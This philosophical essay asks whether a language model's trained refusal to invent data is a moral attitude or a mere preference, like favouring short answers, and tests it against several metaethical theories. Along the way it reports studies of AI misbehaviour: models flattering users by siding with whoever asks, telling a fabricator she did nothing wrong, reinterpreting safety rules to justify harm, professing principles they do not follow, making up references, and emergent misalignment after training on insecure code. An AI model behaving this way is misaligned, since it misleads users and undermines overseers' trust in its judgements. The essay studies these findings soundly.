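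Reasons might help only because they make the training text longer and more detailed. Li and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing three documents with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained them, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions improved the models' behaviour. One model sometimes reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful acts, and explanations reduced the rate from 20 to 2 per cent, while the extra rules reduced it only to 12 per cent. This suggests that explanations contribute something besides length, though the study does not show that the model acts *for* the reasons in the document.

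Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few contrary examples can undo the effect of training a model on documents that describe a motive. They first trained models on documents that described either a charter of fair rules or the pursuit of profit, then on 8,192 example choices of ships for trading runs, which fitted both motives equally well. In tests where the motives conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing just 164 of the examples with choices that favoured profit lowered that figure to 13 per cent, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

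The researchers note that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. They also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but that no later example required. The documents raised one model's rate of following these rules from 19 to 53 per cent, and another's from 26 to 37 per cent. Written principles can therefore affect choices that the examples do not cover, but a model's ability to state a principle is weak evidence that the model will follow it.

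## Whether trained preferences pass the tests for moral disapproval

Suppose preference training gives a language model real desire-like states, including one that makes it refuse to invent measurements and another that makes it favour short answers over long ones. Many philosophers would reject this assumption because they doubt that language models have attitudes at all. If we grant it, we can ask whether the first state is a moral attitude and the second a mere preference.

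Gibbard, Kauppinen, and Björnsson and McPherson developed their accounts to fit human beings and imaginary societies much like ours. This section applies those accounts to trained preferences, which they do not discuss, and the philosophers might not agree with the verdicts below.

### Good answers and moral attitudes

Most tests of models' moral answers don't measure attitudes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. It reports a warning from Haas and colleagues that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which they call the facsimile problem. A model trained on thousands of discussions of research fraud could reproduce Wendy's arguments against Dana whether or not it has anything like Wendy's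 disapproval.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure competence more directly by scoring five skills instead of comparing verdicts. In Dana's case, a model would have to notice that her colleagues relied on her figures, weigh this against her deadline, explain why it matters, reach an overall judgement, and recognise that it needs to know whether she was ill at the time. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, on standard examples models generally did better than people without ethical training, but several did worse than people when the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details.

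Later studies are more favourable to the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that leading models' marking schemes for moral analyses contained 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 short cases and reached an optimistic conclusion about their ability to pick out what matters morally.

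These skills are useful to anyone who disapproves of fraud, but also to a lawyer who defends people accused of it and doesn't care whether they did it. A perfect score would therefore not help solve the moral attitude problem. The scores are more relevant to Björnsson and McPherson's theory, which treats the grounds of a judgement as one of its five features.

Researchers also have to check that they are measuring a stable state. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices between two options could change when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". If a colleague's opinion of Dana depended on how the options were labelled, we would doubt that he had an opinion. To attribute an aversion to a model, a researcher needs to find it across many wordings.

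### Fraud, ketchup and length

Delphi, an early system, shows how a program can use moral words for matters of taste. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi 16 descriptions of unconventional behaviour, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 acts "wrong", including the ketchup example, and treated none as a matter for the person to decide.

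Delphi is far less capable than current models, so we can't infer their mistakes from its mistakes. If a current model sorted the same acts correctly, that would show only that it can identify which acts people call immoral. Greg can do that too, and he can use the word "wrong" correctly while disliking Dana's graphs only for their looks.

Comparing how firmly models hold different answers is more informative. *SWAY* (2026) measured how much more six models agreed with a claim when the prompt nudged them towards it than when it nudged them away. On questions about whether somebody had behaved badly, average scores ranged from 0.13 for a Claude Sonnet model to 0.52 for a Mistral model. In a task about preferences, the lowest average was 0.25, and the Mistral model averaged 1.35. The prompts therefore swayed the models in both tasks, but considerably more on preferences.

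This looks like the difference between Wendy's judgement and a taste for short answers. However, the researchers suggest that preference judgements are easier to influence because they are more ambiguous. People also hold clear preferences firmly and hesitate over unclear moral questions. To test whether subject matter has an effect, researchers would need to compare equally clear moral and non-moral questions, such as whether a scientist may invent data and whether a one-word question needs a ten-page answer.

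### Whether models hold anyone to a standard

On Miller's account, someone making a moral judgement demands that others share her attitude, but a chatbot may agree with everyone. Suppose Dana tells a chatbot that she filled some gaps in her data to meet a deadline, and it tells her that she did nothing wrong. Wendy then describes the same events and asks whether she is right to object, and it tells her that she is. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this moral sycophancy, which means taking the user's side in a moral conflict whichever side it is, and points out that a model can do this only by making inconsistent moral judgements.

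*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found a related inconsistency in seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were systematically more agreeable or less committed when they replied to the person who had described an act or opinion than when they evaluated the same act or opinion independently.

A person can reply kindly without changing her verdict. Wendy might comfort a tearful Dana, choose her words carefully, and still think Dana had acted wrongly. But the models also expressed different judgements. The tolerant vegetarian still thinks eating meat is wrong when she talks to a butcher, and merely refrains from opposing him. A model that tells Dana she did nothing wrong has given up the verdict, at least for that conversation.

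Preference training is not always what makes a model so agreeable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed a small open model, SmolLM3, through its training and measured how often it affirmed the user's perspective or behaviour in answer to open-ended questions:

- The model did so in 36.9 per cent of cases after its initial training on text.
- The figure was 80.9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.
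- The finished model, which had also been through preference training, did so in 74.2 per cent of cases.

So most of the increase came before preference training, which may have reduced it slightly. But the model became more likely to accept the user's description of the situation without challenge, from 91.3 per cent after fine-tuning to 95.2 per cent in the finished version. If Dana calls her fabrication "tidying up", a model that accepts the description has much less opportunity to object.

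A model might refuse every request for fake measurements, however users phrase it, so its refusal to invent data could be firmer than these conversational verdicts. But this would only show that the model has a strong aversion to fabricating data, whereas Blackburn requires opposition to other people who lack the aversion. A model that refuses but tells Dana that her own fabrication was fine has the aversion but doesn't demand it of others. The smuggler who wants others to condemn smuggling is the opposite case, because he isn't averse to smuggling himself.

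When developers use a model to rank answers from other models, it applies a standard to something other than its own conduct. It can penalise an answer for containing invented data, but it can penalise one for being long in the same way. To test for Blackburn's demand, one could show the model a second assistant that supplied the fake measurements and a third that described this as harmless. To pass, the model would have to criticise both, even when the user sided with them.

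The existing evidence makes it doubtful that the refusal to fabricate includes a demand that others agree. Nothing suggests that the preference for short answers includes one, or that models with this preference object to people who enjoy long answers. Experiments in which models resist being changed would not change either conclusion, since a person can also be determined to keep her taste in music without demanding that others share it.

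### Whether models connect wrongness with blame

Gibbard ties wrongness to guilt and resentment but distinguishes wrong acts from blameworthy agents, and models would need to draw a similar distinction. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that, in psychologists' accounts, someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without deserving blame. If the outcome was unintended, people ask whether the agent could have prevented it and had an obligation to do so. Dana's strange reaction to a new medicine would matter in answering these questions.

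*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models with people on health-care cases. The models agreed almost completely with people about how responsible patients were for their behaviour. Like people, they gave lower ratings when a patient had stopped the harmful behaviour after a diagnosis. But in the same cases, they were much less willing than people to say that a patient was at fault. People's answers did not change in this way when the question mentioned fault instead of responsibility.

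The models evidently do not treat "responsible" and "at fault" as equivalent, for at least two possible reasons. Their answers may reflect a view of blame like Gilbert Harman's, that a person can judge conduct without endorsing guilt or resentment. Or training may have made them avoid saying unkind things about anyone, which is closer to good manners than to a moral view. Illness is also an unusual subject, because many people think it cruel to blame the sick. Fraud would be a better test, since hardly anybody thinks it cruel to say that a healthy scientist who invented her data was at fault.

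In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers induced anger in models, partly by changing the models' internal activity directly, and asked them about cases of negligence unrelated to the anger. When the models reasoned before answering, they tended to assign more blame and recommend more punishment, as angry people do. When they answered without reasoning, the effect could shrink, disappear or reverse.

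This suggests that some models contain a fragile connection between something like anger and something like blame. Gibbard needs a different connection, because he asks whether the judge thinks anger is warranted. Wendy would not think that anger from an unrelated quarrel warranted a harsher view of Dana.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tests models on guilt, shame and embarrassment after someone breaks a norm, and on responses that range from gossip to physical confrontation. A model can learn a lot about these responses from human text, but endorsing a response means thinking it warranted, not just expecting it. An anthropologist can correctly predict that a village will shun a thief and still think the villagers are wrong to do it.

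Gibbard's account also applies to one's own acts. Chatbots often apologise, but *Beyond bullshit* argues that their apologies are bullshit, because making a morally serious apology requires a kind of linguistic agency, and the apology matters only if the speaker has moral agency.

Even if the model has a desire-like state, its apology does less than Wendy's would if she had invented the data. Mason explained making amends partly as restoring trust. When a chatbot admits that it made up a reference and supplies a real one, it repairs some of the damage to that user. But the conversation does not normally change the model, which may make up another reference for the next user. It may also apologize in much the same words for an answer that was too long.

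A useful experiment would show a model two records of the same fabrication, one from its own earlier conversation and one from another assistant's, and ask how serious each was and what each assistant should do about it. A model that excused only its own fabrication would resemble Bob, the furious bingo player, who doesn't consider what he would say if he had won. We don't yet know whether the refusal is linked to blame, but the preference for short answers clearly isn't, because apologizing for length doesn't involve thinking that anybody deserves resentment.

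### Learning from moral judges

Kauppinen's refined thesis seems at first to exclude language models. A model does not grow up among people who are angry with it, and if it cannot be angry, it is hard to see how it could imagine Paul's anger at John. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models have no childhood and do not pass through stages of moral development.

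The stages come from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that people progress from avoiding punishment, through respect for rules and social order, to reasoning about rights and universal principles. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classified more than 600 responses to moral dilemmas from 13 models. Most responses fell in the two highest of the six stages, regardless of model size, whereas most adults reason at the fourth. So models have probably learned the vocabulary of principled reasoning without the development that usually comes before it.

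But Kauppinen doesn't require development through stages, and his clause about emulating people who sometimes sympathise impartially may cover the model. A model learns from text by millions of such people, and its human raters presumably are too. If learning from them counts as emulation, the refusal to invent data may satisfy the clause even if the model has never imagined anyone's anger.

The word "emulating" suggests deference to good judges, like the colour-blind man's deference to people with normal sight. A model also adapts to people, but often to the wrong ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence of "moral mimicry", in which models fit their justifications to the apparent identity of the prompt's author. If Bob is the user, the model may therefore emulate him whether or not he is a good judge.

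Kauppinen suggests a further test. He thinks people who follow moral rules without understanding what the rules are for show this by applying them rigidly in cases that plainly call for an exception. Suppose a teacher asks a model for twenty made-up measurements and says she will label them as invented and use them to teach averages. Nobody will be deceived. A model that refuses has probably learned to avoid a kind of request, whereas a model that helps her but refuses Dana has at least responded to what makes fabrication objectionable.

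The emulation clause by itself also fails to distinguish a model's aversion to fabrication from its aversion to long answers. The raters who prefer short answers may be the same people who prefer honest ones, and they sometimes sympathise impartially. Kauppinen could say that the model must emulate these people in the judgements they base on sympathy. But rankings do not record the raters' reasons, so they cannot show which judgements the model has copied.

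Kauppinen requires a moral attitude to have the right functional role, including moral authority, as well as the right history. If the next user can talk a model out of its verdict, the verdict lacks that authority for the model. The refusal to fabricate may therefore have an acceptable history and still not be a moral attitude. The preference for short answers fails the test because it lacks the right role, even if its history is much the same as the refusal's.

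### An imitation heart

Björnsson and McPherson do not require any single feature, so their theory is the most likely to count an unusual case as a moral judgement. The refusal to invent data scores unevenly on their list:

1. Aversion is what we have assumed for the sake of argument.
2. Acceptance is uncertain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the worry that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of its own. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, examined GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and later writers cite the study as evidence of gaps between the principles models endorse and their judgements about particular cases. Both models are now old.
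3. Engagement is partial. Models readily give arguments for their verdicts, but they often stop arguing when the user disagrees.
4. Grounds are the models' strongest feature, since they are good at identifying harm and deception.
5. Social hostility is weak. Withholding cooperation is a mild form of it, and a refusal withholds cooperation. But a model that has refused to invent Dana's data will usually help her format her references a moment later, whereas Wendy might think twice about working with Dana at all.

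The preference for short answers shares an aversion with moral disapproval, and perhaps some engagement, since a model can argue for brevity, but it has neither of the two distinctive features. Even if one were generous about the refusal, the better candidate in the same model would count as moral disapproval before this preference did, as in the case of the musical snob.

On this theory, the features of a typical wrongness-judgement also tend to support one another. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for something similar in open models by training simple classifiers to detect six moral themes, such as harm, cheating and betrayal, from the models' internal activity. The patterns for the six themes overlapped without merging into one, and they overlapped more than the patterns for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

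It follows that the models represent different moral topics as related. But a librarian who shelves books on theft next to books on murder also treats the topics as related, and can do so without disapproving of either. Björnsson and McPherson require connections between aversion, acceptance and hostility towards the *same* act. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers often call part of a model moral because it responds differently to moral and immoral content, without checking whether it also responds differently when other norms are followed or broken. A part that responded as strongly to breaches of etiquette would not help to distinguish Wendy from the librarian who fines people for late books.

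Studies of emergent misalignment give more direct evidence about how dispositions change together. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Since the code was equally insecure in both cases, the models seem to have learned something from the apparent deception.

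Narrow training can therefore shift many of a model's dispositions at once, as one would expect if they were linked. But these links are between different kinds of bad behaviour. A person who becomes generally unscrupulous may start to lie, cheat and steal without changing her opinion of liars. For Björnsson and McPherson's purposes, researchers would need to weaken a model's aversion to fabricating data and see whether it also became slower to criticise others for fabricating data and to admit when it had done so itself.

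Baines and colleagues' model kept endorsing its charter in conversation after it had largely stopped following it, which suggests that a model can have some of these features without the others. People can be hypocrites too, but the theory holds that guilt and the hostility of others bring their conduct and opinions back into agreement. It is unclear what, other than further training, would do this in a model.

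A model does not fit Björnsson and McPherson's description of a damaged case, because it has never been an ordinary moral judge. It could be an unfinished case, like a child still learning what is wrong, but training is not the process that normally produces moral judges. The closest comparison is with an imitation, such as an artificial heart, which counts as a heart because its makers intend it to be one and it is similar enough to a natural one. The intention here belongs to the makers, whereas the psychopath himself intends to join in other people's moral discussions.

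Developers intend their models to address moral questions. If a maker's intention is enough to give something a function, as it gives an artificial heart the function of pumping blood, a model may be in a better position than the psychopath. Two of Dana's colleagues who disagree about dropping an odd measurement might both consult a model, accept its reasons and end up following the same rule. Its answers would then have helped them coordinate, which is what moral discussion is for. But if the model gives each of them the answer he wants, they will disagree as much as before.

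People also have less reason to accommodate a model than a stubborn neighbour. We count the neighbour as a moral judge partly because argument might change what he does tomorrow. Argument can change a model's answer within a conversation, but the next user ordinarily starts with the original model. A lasting change requires persuading the people who train it.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) is less favourable to the models than the comparison with hearts. It reviews evidence that their scores on tests of moral reasoning fall when researchers change the language or wording, and argues that this fits pattern matching better than reasoning from principles. An imitation has to be similar enough to the real thing, and a pump that worked in only one kind of room would be a poor heart. On balance, the refusal to fabricate is at most a borderline case of a wrongness-judgement, and it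 is even that only because of the community of human judges around it. If only language models exchanged moral words, and nothing had ever cared about fraud, the models would have no moral disapproval to imitate.

### Reasons and pressure

Wendy changed her mind about the odd measurement for a reason. She would have been less admirable if she had changed it because her head of department frowned. A model that gives up a verdict may likewise be responding to a reason or to pressure, and simply counting changed answers does not distinguish the two.

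*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) criticises earlier studies for counting every departure from a model's first answer as giving in. The researchers tested eight models on moral dilemmas in which each option is defensible. They conclude that sycophancy is the visible part of a broader mechanism by which models update their beliefs, and that researchers can measure it in ways that distinguish healthy revision from giving in. A forum post about a smaller experiment, *do language models have consistent moral views*, found that models changed their answers only in certain scenarios and in response to certain kinds of argument. Its author infers that these changes reflect something more structured than a reaction to pressure, but does not infer that the models hold moral views.

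The reasons that models write down before answering are weaker evidence of moral disapproval. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes cases in which a user's stated preference changed the whole justification. The model treated the user's opinion as authoritative on a moral question, or described its task as giving the user what he wanted, instead of weighing fairness or the number of lives at stake. People usually treat their moral convictions as independent of authority. If Wendy decided that fabrication was acceptable because Dana wanted it to be, we would say that she had stopped thinking about the moral question.

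Kasat found a different failure in some of the 13 models, which justified one course of action but chose another. This persisted in larger models and under different prompts. A model might argue that deceiving a patient is always wrong and then choose to deceive one. An expressivist who identifies moral disapproval by its place in reasoning needs the verdict to follow from the reasons given, which it sometimes doesn't in these models.

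People fail in these ways too, and a weak-willed flatterer can still make moral judgements, so the mixed results do not rule out that the refusal to fabricate is moral. But they could not establish that it is moral either, because a model can inquire in the same way about length, which is not a moral matter. It can check whether a reader needs more detail, learn that she is an expert in a hurry, and conclude with good reason that its first draft was too long.

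Köhler separated moral from other normative judgements partly by their control over resentment, which leads back to the unsettled evidence about blame.

### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that both preferences are real desire-like states.

| Account | Refusing to fabricate data | Preferring short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the attitude | Could pass | Could pass equally well |
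| Demand that others share it (Blackburn, Miller) | Doubtful, because models often side with whoever is asking | Fails |
| Link to blame (Gibbard) | Unproven, because models judge responsibility but are reluctant to find fault | Fails |
| History (Kauppinen) | May meet the emulation clause, but seems to lack the authority he also requires | May meet the clause's wording, but lacks the authority |
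| Cluster of features (Björnsson and McPherson) | At most a borderline case, like an imitation heart | Fails, because it lacks moral grounds and hostility |
| Part in inquiry | Passes in part, because models revise for reasons and under pressure | Could pass equally well |
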